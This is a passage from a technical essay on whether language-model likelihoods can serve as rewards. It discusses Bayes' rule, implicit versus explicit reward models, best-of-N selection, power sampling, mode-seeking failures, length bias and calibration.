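| Model | Tokens dropped | Tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Autoregressive, label before the text | 37.8% | 28.9% |
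| Autoregressive, label after the text | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Masked language model | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Diffusion model | 54.4% | 35.6% |

Both autoregressive versions tolerated less noise than the encoder. The diffusion model tolerated the most, so this weakness isn't common to all generative models. It probably did better because it learns from corrupted text.

Even a very accurate generative classifier would be only indirect evidence that likelihood works as a reward. The classifier compares the likelihood of one text under several labels. Anything that makes the text improbable in general, such as its length or a rare name, lowers its likelihood about equally under every label, so the effect mostly cancels. A likelihood reward compares different texts under one distribution, so these effects stay in the score.

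### The term that likelihood leaves out

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Suppose that each response to a prompt $x$ turns out either good or not. The chance that a particular response $y$ is good is

$$p(\text{good}\mid x,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x,\text{good})\,p(\text{good}\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)=\log p(y\mid x,\text{good})-\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(\text{good}\mid x)$$

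The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the ranking depends only on the other two. A model trained only on good responses provides the first term, but using that term alone as the reward leaves out $-\log p(y\mid x)$, which corrects for how common the response is in general. A model trained on text of all kinds provides only $\log p(y\mid x)$, which enters the formula with a minus sign. A response that is rare overall is usually rare among good responses too, so rarity alone doesn't make it better.

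Suppose 30% of the responses to a prompt are good. People who send the same prompt can need different things, so the same reply is good only some of the time. Suppose also that we are comparing two replies, one generic and one specific.

| Reply | $p(y\mid\text{good})$ | $p(y)$ | $p(\text{good}\mid y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.3 × 0.010 / 0.020 = 0.15 |
| Specific | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.3 × 0.004 / 0.002 = 0.60 |

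The generic reply is 10 times as likely as the specific one overall and 2.5 times as likely among good responses, so it ranks higher by either likelihood. But it is good only 15% of the time, half the average rate, while the specific reply is good 60% of the time. The generic reply makes up 1% of good responses only because it makes up 2% of all responses. Even a perfect model of good responses would therefore rank these two replies in the wrong order.

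A reply that is more likely than another among good responses is the better reply only if its lead in $\log p(y\mid x,\text{good})$ is larger than its lead in $\log p(y\mid x)$. Here the generic reply leads by 0.92 on the first measure and 2.30 on the second, so it is the worse reply.

The correction also removes the penalty for unusual wording. In the Canberra example, right responses have 55% of the probability. "Canberra." makes up 54.5% of that share and "The capital is Canberra." makes up 27.3%. Bayes' rule gives 0.55 × 0.545 / 0.30 = 1 for the first and 0.55 × 0.273 / 0.15 = 1 for the second. "Sydney." gets zero because it never occurs among right responses.

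A discriminative reward model learns to estimate the left-hand side of the equation from labels. The generative approach needs two likelihoods, one for good responses and one for responses in general. Other rewards built on likelihood ratios have a similar form, including DPO's implicit reward, which compares a response's likelihood under a policy trained on preferences with its likelihood under the reference policy. Experiments can therefore test whether a likelihood ratio learned from labels ranks responses as well as a model that scores them directly.

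### The same preferences, two kinds of reward

An explicit reward model runs the prompt and response through a language model. It then applies a linear head, which is a single layer of weights, to the hidden representation, the list of numbers the network computes after reading the whole response. DPO's implicit reward can start from the same language model and learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss.

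*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) is an early systematic comparison of implicit and explicit reward models, using Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on the training dataset's held-out pairs and in more than 90% of those on the other datasets. On those other datasets, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

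Lin and colleagues also measured the effect on training. In iterative DPO, the model writes new responses, a scorer picks the better and worse ones, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. They started with a small Gemma model that had been through one round of DPO and won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following. After two more rounds, it won 13.9% with an explicit scorer and 11.1% with the implicit one. The implicit reward still helped, but it raised the win rate by only 1.0 percentage point, compared with 3.8 for the explicit scorer.

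### Does a scorer have to generate what it verifies?

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, by Noam Razin and colleagues, tests and rejects one explanation for this gap, which is that an implicit reward is harder to learn. The argument is that raising the reward of a correct response also raises its probability, so the model has to learn to write correct responses as well as recognise them. For many problems, writing a solution is much harder than checking one.

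The theoretical argument uses a new model formed by reweighting a reference model as in the KL-regularised solution, with a reward of $\delta$ for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. The log-ratio between the new model and the reference then ranks every correct response above every incorrect one, but the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts and $\delta/\beta=2$, the new model solves it about seven times in a billion.

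The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general unless P = NP. Razin and colleagues generated 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs, each with ten points and at least one Hamiltonian cycle. For each graph, they paired an ordering of the points that forms such a cycle with one that doesn't. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward model on the pairs from the training graphs, starting from Pythia-1B, a small language model.

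| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Test accuracy | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The implicit model ranked the pairs slightly better than the explicit one. However, the implicit model produced no correct cycles when it generated one answer for every training and test graph. The results were similar with graphs of 8 and 12 points and with other learning rates and values of $\beta$.

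This undercuts the view that a scorer must be able to generate what it verifies. The log-ratio measures the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. A correct cycle whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion gets a higher reward than an incorrect one whose probability stays the same, even though the model will almost never write either.

The log-ratio starts at zero, so the model must have learned to distinguish the pairs from the 1,000 labelled examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a language model can verify cycles without labels. A good implicit scorer can still be a useless policy, as this one was. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating answers may help explain why DPO policies often do worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning on an explicit reward.

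### How training on one wording affects another

Razin and colleagues trace the gap to the way each type of reward learns. Suppose training takes one step on a pair with prompt $x$, preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$. The question is how this changes the reward for some other prompt and response, $(\bar x,\bar y)$. To make the analysis tractable, they keep the hidden representations $h$ fixed and train only the last layer of weights. For the explicit model, the change is

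$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\,h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is a positive number that grows when the model ranks the training pair badly. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two representations point in a similar direction. The reward of $\bar y$ therefore rises if its representation is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Representations tend to encode meaning, so a paraphrase of a preferred response should also gain reward, even if the two share no words.

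For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\Big(\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y^+)\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y^+_{<l}}\big\rangle-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y^-)\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y^-_{<l}}\big\rangle\Big)$$

The sums run over every pairing of a token in $\bar y$ with a token in the training response. Each pairing has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves:

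$$\rho_{k,l}(v)=\mathbb{1}[\bar y_k=v_l]-\pi(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<l})-\pi(v_l\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_a\pi(a\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(a\mid x,v_{<l})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. If they match, the coefficient is positive and the implicit reward behaves much like the explicit one. If they differ, the coefficient can be negative. This is most likely when each token would have been plausible in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Training on a preferred response can then lower the reward of a response that means the same thing.

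For example, suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the model has four possible one-word replies. The training pair labels "yes" as better than "no", and a small training step raises the logit of "yes" by 0.01 and lowers the logit of "no" by 0.01.

| Reply | In the training pair? | Starting probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | preferred | 0.5 | +0.006 |
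| "sure" | no | 0.3 | −0.004 |
| "no" | rejected | 0.1 | −0.014 |
| "never" | no | 0.1 | −0.004 |

The logits of "sure" and "never" haven't changed, but probabilities must sum to 1, so when "yes" gains probability, both replies lose it in the same proportion. Their implicit rewards therefore stay equal however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token responses with fixed representations. In that setting, an implicit reward model that fits its training data perfectly still ranks pairs of unseen tokens with exactly 50% accuracy. An explicit model can rank them correctly if its representations separate good replies from bad ones.

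### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The proof's assumptions are restrictive, so the paper's experiments train all of the network's weights and use longer responses. In the most controlled experiment, 80 training prompts ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred responses are sentences such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones include "My judgement: no". Explicit and implicit reward models both reached 100% accuracy on these responses, for training prompts and new ones. When the researchers substituted paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models stayed at 100% while the implicit ones fell to about 2%.

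An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit rewards were nearly always higher for disagreement. The choice of paraphrases may have contributed to this. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do half of the rejected training responses, so training probably lowered the reward for starting that way. This supports the claim that the rewards depend on tokens, but other paraphrases might have produced a less extreme result.

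For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between chat responses. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. They also tested the models on mathematics and code from RewardBench, a set of response pairs for evaluating reward models, and on RewardMATH, which has pairs of mathematical solutions. They then repeated the experiment, training on RewardMATH instead. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the six models.

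| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Chat | RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8 | 51.5 |
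| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| RewardMATH | Chat | 48.7 | 47.5 |

The models trained on RewardMATH give the clearest support for the token-level account. Implicit and explicit reward models both ranked new pairs from that dataset almost perfectly, but on math pairs from RewardBench the implicit models were close to chance while the explicit ones made almost no mistakes.

The chat results are less clear. The explicit models are ahead by 10.8 points on paraphrases, but they were already ahead by 10.6 on the original responses, so paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both types. Translation into French lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 10.7 points and the implicit models' by only 3.0. Razin and colleagues explain the gap on the original responses as they explain the gap on paraphrases, because a new test response also expresses familiar kinds of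 content in different words. That is plausible, but the chat results still don't show implicit rewards losing more accuracy when only the wording changes.

Lin and colleagues had found no gap on pairs from the training dataset. The size of the training set may partly explain the difference, since Razin and colleagues used only 2,000 chat pairs and went through them five times. With so few examples, many phrasings in the test responses would be new to the model.

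Razin and colleagues also tried to rule out other explanations for the gap, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on chat. An implicit reward sums over every token in the response, while an explicit one uses only the final representation. Giving the explicit model the average of all the representations didn't remove the gap. Dropping the reference model, which turns the implicit reward into the trained policy's plain log-likelihood, didn't remove it either, so the weakness doesn't come from dividing by the reference probability.

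They also trained a scorer that works like the probability-of-"True" reward, with "Yes" in place of "True". Its reward is also a token probability, but it behaved like the explicit models. After training on RewardMATH, it got 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics, compared with 51.5% for the implicit reward. The implicit reward does worse because it scores a response by the probability of the response's own words.

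Implicit rewards did as well as explicit models, or better, when the test subject differed from the training subject. After training on chat, they beat the explicit models by 22.4 points on RewardBench mathematics and by 7.6 on code, and tied with them on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, they were 13.6 points ahead on code, though both types were slightly below chance on chat. Lin and colleagues found explicit models ahead on nearly every new dataset, but those datasets were all chat, instruction-following or summarisation, and so were closer to the training data. Razin and colleagues don't have an explanation for the implicit rewards' advantage, so there is little basis for predicting which type will rank better on a subject that neither has seen.

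## How well do likelihoods rank outputs when nothing is trained on them?

Unlike an implicit reward, which learns its ranking from labelled pairs, an ordinary language model's likelihoods are learned without any labels of good and bad. The simplest way to test how well they rank responses is best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the test measures only ranking.

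### The most likely of fifty samples

Huang and colleagues ran this best-of-N test on seven models, including Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. They used questions from six tasks, which covered grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), logic puzzles (ProntoQA), and college biology, physics and chemistry. Each model generated 50 responses per question at temperature 1, which leaves its sampling probabilities unchanged. The response with the highest summed log-likelihood counted as the model's answer.

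The answer selected by likelihood was right more often than a random sample for every pairing of model and task. A random sample is a weak baseline, because sampling at temperature 1 lets in improbable tokens that can spoil an otherwise sound solution. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, is a stronger baseline and needs only one response. Selection by likelihood beat greedy decoding often but not always, and every model improved on at least one task.

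Correct solutions also tended to be more likely than incorrect ones. For Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, a larger share of correct solutions than of incorrect ones had log-likelihoods above any given threshold. The pattern was similar on GSM8K and for Mistral-7B on MATH, and weaker on ProntoQA. This comparison pools different questions, so the best-of-50 result, which compares responses to the same question, is better evidence about using likelihood as a training reward.

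Accuracy usually levelled off after 10 or 20 samples and sometimes fell with more. Huang and colleagues found two causes. Some models, such as Llama-3.2-3B, were too weak at the task for their likelihoods to be informative. In other cases, such as GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the most likely responses were short and skipped the working. Averaging the log-likelihood over length or taking a majority vote generally improved accuracy more than using the summed log-likelihood. The 50 samples almost always included a correct answer, but selection by likelihood often failed to pick it.

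### Selecting by self-certainty

In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) ran a similar test with self-certainty as the score. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly, with 32 samples per question on LiveBench-Math and 64 on the others. In CRUXEval, the model predicts the output of short computer programs.

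| Method | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 12.2 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 39.9 |
| First response with a readable answer | 17.7 | 82.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Highest self-certainty | 22.0 | 88.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Majority vote | 26.3 | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50.4 |

Choosing responses by self-certainty beat greedy decoding on all four benchmarks. Some of that gain came from filtering, because Kang and colleagues discarded every response without a readable answer before ranking the rest. On LiveBench-Math, taking the first response that passed the filter raised the score from 12.2% to 17.7%, and choosing by self-certainty added another 4.3 points.

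Majority voting did better still on every benchmark, using the same samples and ignoring the probabilities. Kang and colleagues also combined the two methods by weighting each response's vote according to its self-certainty rank. The best version averaged 56.5% over all the settings they tried, against 56.2% for plain voting, so the ranking added very little. Voting also did better on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained for long reasoning. With 64 samples, it scored 87.6% on mid-level MATH problems, against 84.1% for self-certainty.

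Another combination, choosing the answer whose responses had the highest average self-certainty, failed badly. Its score on MATH fell from 46.9% with eight samples to 32.9% with 64. A common answer has an average near the middle of the range, while an answer that appears once can have an extreme score by luck, and more samples produce more of these one-off answers.

Self-certainty is most useful where voting among responses is not possible. On LiveCodeBench, where models write programs and hardly any two programs are the same, it beat greedy decoding for both models tested, and its accuracy grew with the number of samples.

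### Sampling from a sharpened model

Selection can only choose among the responses a model happens to write. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead tried to draw responses from a sharpened version of the model, called the power distribution:

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=4$, the value they mostly used, a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the sampling temperature to 1/4 looks similar, but it raises each next-token probability to the fourth power separately, which ignores what follows. Suppose a model can open a solution with A, which has probability 0.4 and leads to a single continuation, or B, which has probability 0.6 and splits evenly between two continuations. Low-temperature sampling weights A by $0.4^4$ and B by $0.6^4$, so it picks B 84% of the time. The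 power distribution weights A by $0.4^4$ and B by $0.3^4+0.3^4$, so it picks A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most likely complete solution.

Computing the sum in the denominator is impossible for real text, so Karan and Du approximated the distribution with a Markov chain. Their algorithm cuts the current response at a random point, writes a new ending, and accepts or rejects it using a ratio that favours the more likely version. It repeats this ten times for each block of 192 tokens, which uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table compares it with GRPO trained on correct answers to MATH problems. MATH500 is a subset of MATH, and HumanEval has 164 programming problems.

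| Benchmark and model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

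Sampling with a model's own likelihoods, without training or a checker, thus recovered most of GRPO's gain on mathematics for the two Qwen models and exceeded its gain on code. But low temperature alone accounts for well over half of the improvement in mathematics, and power sampling adds another 3 to 8 points. The largest win over GRPO, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is weak evidence of the sampler's quality because GRPO had made that model worse.

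Other researchers soon reduced the computation the method needs. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a speedup of up to ten times over the original. *Power-SMC* (2026), which extends many partial responses in parallel and periodically drops the poor ones, matched or exceeded the original's accuracy in 13 of 16 settings.

### What the 2026 tests found

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) asked in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* whether these samplers work by reaching the power distribution or merely by picking likely responses. Two whole responses can differ by 10 in log-likelihood. Raising their likelihoods to the fourth power turns that difference into a factor of $e^{40}$, so in practice the samplers keep whichever candidate is more likely, almost regardless of $\alpha$. Talwar and colleagues therefore compared Power-SMC with plain best-of-N selection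 among low-temperature samples. They also tried a version that, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely of 16 partial responses and copies them.

| Method | MATH500: Qwen base | MATH500: Qwen instruct | MATH500: Phi | GPQA: Qwen base | GPQA: Qwen instruct | GPQA: Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 | 28.6 | 35.9 | 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 29.4 |
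| Best-of-N, summed log-likelihood | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 36.5 | 28.6 |
| Best-of-N, length-averaged | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 36.5 | 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with copying | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 | 32.6 | 26.5 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 35.8 | 28.0 |

On mathematics, simple selection recovers nearly all of Power-SMC's gain. This supports Huang and colleagues' claim that likelihood carries usable information about correctness, but the table also shows that these methods improve little on low-temperature sampling. For the Qwen instruct model, the best of them adds 1.6 points. On GPQA, no method is consistently ahead, and with only 198 questions, differences of three points could be due to chance.

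*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Karan and Du's original power sampling algorithm on newer models. On MATH500, it beat ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 by 2.4 to 3.5 points on all three base models, while reinforcement learning on correct answers gained 13 points on each. On the harder AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, power sampling beat greedy decoding in one of four comparisons, by 0.4 points, and lost the other three by 3 to 7 points. It also raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

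### Unfamiliar images with high likelihoods

A model can predict its data well and still give high likelihoods to inputs unlike that data. In the standard demonstration, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of generative model on photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

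House-number images are easy to predict because they are smoother, with fewer changes from one pixel to the next. An image's likelihood combines thousands of these small predictions, which can outweigh the few that depend on what the image shows. A text's likelihood combines token predictions in the same way. Most tokens in a mathematical solution are routine wording or copied symbols, and a wrong step may lower the probability of only a few tokens.

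Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a remedy. They trained a second model on inputs with random corruptions, so that it learned mainly the general statistics of the data, and scored each input by

$$\log p(y)-\log p_{\text{background}}(y)$$

Features that make an input easy to predict in general raise its log-likelihood under both models, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels their effect. This greatly improved detection of unfamiliar images and of DNA from unfamiliar bacteria. The subtraction has the same form as the one Bayes' rule requires for ranking good responses, and both need a second model that captures the right background.

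### The most probable output is not a typical one

Even with a perfect model, the single most probable output (the mode) can be unlike nearly everything the model produces. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and we toss it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a probability of 13%. Nearly all samples contain between 4 and 17 tails. Statisticians call the outputs that make up most of the probability the typical set, and the mode lies outside it.

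Choosing the likeliest of a few samples doesn't come close to finding the mode. The likeliest of 50 such sequences usually has three to five tails, which puts it at the edge of the typical set but still far from the mode of 100 heads. Best-of-50 results are therefore weak evidence of how good the most likely response would be.

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used exact search to find the most probable translation of each sentence under an English–German model. For more than half of the sentences, that translation was empty. An empty translation needs only one token, the end marker. If the model gives that token a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the start, the empty translation has a log-likelihood of −9.2, which is higher than the −12.8 of a good 25-token translation whose tokens each have probability 0.6. The usual approximate search rarely found the empty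 output, so its errors hid this flaw in the model.

Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the most probable translation is the wrong target, because it has so little of the total probability that it need not represent the distribution. Random samples from their translation models had realistic lengths and word frequencies. They recommended choosing the translation that is most similar, on average, to the other samples. If outputs count as similar only when they have the same final answer, this rule is majority voting.

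These translation models were small by today's standards, but newer language models also prefer short outputs. Talwar and colleagues trained copies of language models to sample from the power distribution itself, which earlier samplers had failed to reach. With the Qwen base model, the responses became very short. Responses from Karan and Du's approximate sampler had averaged 679 tokens, slightly longer than the base model's 600. Talwar and colleagues conclude that approximate samplers avoid the collapse in length because they don't converge. Imperfect search had protected the translation results in the same way.

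### Length and repetition

Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes the direct advantage of short responses. In Talwar and colleagues' table, this raises the Qwen base model's MATH500 score by 4.6 points and makes little difference elsewhere. It can also favor long responses. In Kang and colleagues' samples, longer responses tended to have higher average log-probabilities and higher negative entropy. Self-certainty was almost unrelated to length.

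A long response can raise its average log-probability by repeating itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model predicts the next repetition with near certainty. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, then loops for 400 more at −0.01 each. The sum falls slightly, from −50 to −54, but the average rises from −0.5 to −0.11. A response that never reaches an answer can therefore outscore a sound solution. Kang and colleagues found that average log-probability favoured responses without an answer, many of which had looped, stopped early or run on too long. On LiveBench-Math, selecting responses by average log-probability stopped improving results after about 16 samples, while selecting by self-certainty kept improving them up to 64.

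### One answer, several routes

The Canberra example showed how a model can divide an answer's probability among wordings. Sharpening makes the effect worse. With $\alpha=4$, "Sydney." rises from 35% to 63%, while the three wordings of "Canberra" fall from a combined 55% to 37%, so the most likely answer changes from the correct one to Sydney.

In longer problems, the probability is also split among lines of reasoning. To measure how much this hurts accuracy, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, drew eight responses per problem from three models and compared a vote that counted every response equally with one that weighted each response by $\pi(y\mid x)^{3}$. This weighting makes samples from the original model stand in for samples from the power distribution with $\alpha=4$. The table gives the percentage scores on their mathematics and physics benchmarks.

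| Benchmark and model | First response | Equal votes | Likelihood-weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveAoPSBench, Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 |
| PHYSICS, Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 |
| PHYSICS, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 |
| PHYSICS, Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 |

Weighting votes by likelihood did worse than counting them equally in all six cases, by up to 18.5 points. On a third benchmark, made up of programming problems, weighting did better with two models and worse with Nemotron.

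A gap of 10 in log-likelihood changes a response's weight by a factor of $e^{30}$, about ten trillion, so the single most likely response usually decides the weighted vote. The experiment therefore comes close to a best-of-8 test of summed log-likelihood. The most likely response beat the first one in seven of the nine settings, which again suggests that likelihood ranks responses somewhat better than chance. With Nemotron on mathematics and physics, however, choosing the most likely response did worse than no selection.

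Yang and colleagues also found that sharpening can raise the total probability of correct responses and still make the vote worse. In one setting, that total rose from 43% to 46% on average. Over the same problems, the correct answer's average lead over the most probable wrong answer fell from 13 percentage points to −7, because the wrong answer's probability grew faster. Measuring only the accuracy of single responses would not be enough to detect this.

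### What a score for the whole text corrects

If likelihoods contain systematic errors, a second model may be able to learn them. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, kept a language model fixed and multiplied its probability by a correction:

$$P(y\mid x)\propto P_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(-E(x,y)\big)$$

The energy $E$ comes from a network that reads the whole text at once and outputs one number. Training it needs no partition function. The network learns to tell human continuations of a passage from continuations sampled from the language model, giving low energy to the human ones. For a perfect classifier of this kind,

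$$-E(x,y)=\log\frac{P_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is exactly the error in the language model's log-likelihood. To generate text, Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 continuations from the language model and then picked one of them at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(-E)$.

The improvement was measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On news text, an ordinary language model with 408 million parameters had a perplexity of 13.9, while a smaller language model and its energy network, with the same total number of parameters, had about 12.4. Human raters preferred the corrected text on 56% of passages. Real and generated passages differed in log-likelihood by an average of 21.6 under the original model and 6.2 under a corrected one. The corrected model also repeated itself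 slightly less, though still more than people do.

Energy networks that used context on both sides of each word clearly improved human ratings, while one that processed text only from left to right, like the language model, did not. Doubling the size of the ordinary language model lowered its perplexity, but raters had no strong preference for the result. So some of the errors people noticed were visible in the text as a whole, and better next-token prediction had not removed them.

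These models had a few hundred million parameters and wrote only 40 tokens at a time, so the size of the errors doesn't carry over to current models. The limit isn't fundamental either, since Blondel and colleagues proved that a next-token model can represent any energy function. The correction makes text more like human text, but not necessarily more correct. Because the method only reweights samples, it cannot help if the language model never writes a good response.

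### When selection by likelihood helps

Selection by likelihood has worked best on problems the model can already mostly solve. Talwar and colleagues' trained sampler got the best results in their study with the Qwen instruct model, reaching 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. With the weaker Phi model, it trailed Power-SMC on mathematics. Power sampling improved the results of Zhang and colleagues' models on MATH500 but not on AIME. Yang and colleagues' two worst results came from the model with the lowest accuracy on those benchmarks.

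Overall accuracy is only a rough guide to how much a model will gain, though, because the Qwen base model started at 39% on MATH500 and gained the most. The kind of mistake probably matters more. If a model's errors are mostly slips, each wrong response contains an improbable token, and preferring likely responses removes these errors. Lowering the temperature removes many of the same slips, which would explain why it produces so much of the gain. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, preferring likely responses selects that answer more often.

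The responses being compared also need to be complete and similar in length and form. Otherwise, summing token log-likelihoods favors responses that leave out the reasoning, and averaging them can favor padding or repetition. When answers can be matched, responses that give the same answer need to be counted together, which is why voting outperformed likelihood in most of these experiments. Likelihood is more useful for tasks such as writing code, where there is no simple way to vote.

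The favourable results all come from choosing among a limited number of the model's own responses. Exact search in translation and Talwar and colleagues' trained sampler both went further towards the most likely outputs, and returned empty or very short ones. Reinforcement learning with likelihood as the reward also pushes towards the most likely outputs, so a score that picks well among 50 samples may still be a poor one to maximise.

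## Does good calibration make a likelihood ranking reliable?

Pretrained language models often have well-calibrated probabilities, but this doesn't guarantee that those probabilities will work well as a reward. A training reward has to rank responses to the same question, and calibration only measures how well confidence matches accuracy over many questions.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. The usual measure of departures from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the accuracy in each bin $B_m$ with its average confidence:

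$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.9 and gets 40 right, then gives another 50 with confidence 0.6 and gets 30 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.05.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

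$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

If answers have a true chance $p$ of being right and the model gives them confidence $c$, the expected Brier score is $p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$. The second term measures miscalibration. The first is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so the score also improves when a model separates answers that are probably right from answers that are probably wrong. ECE does not measure this separation, so a model that gets 60% of questions right can have a perfect ECE by giving every answer a confidence of 0.6.

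A signal can be better calibrated than another but worse at ranking answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of measuring a DeepSeek model's confidence on 99 trivia questions. Agreement with three further samples had an ECE of 0.064 and an AUROC of 0.765. Asking the model for the probability that its answer was correct gave a worse ECE, 0.133, but a much better AUROC, 0.920. These figures are rough because the model made only nine errors. On four of the nine, all three further samples repeated the error.

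### Sixty right out of a hundred

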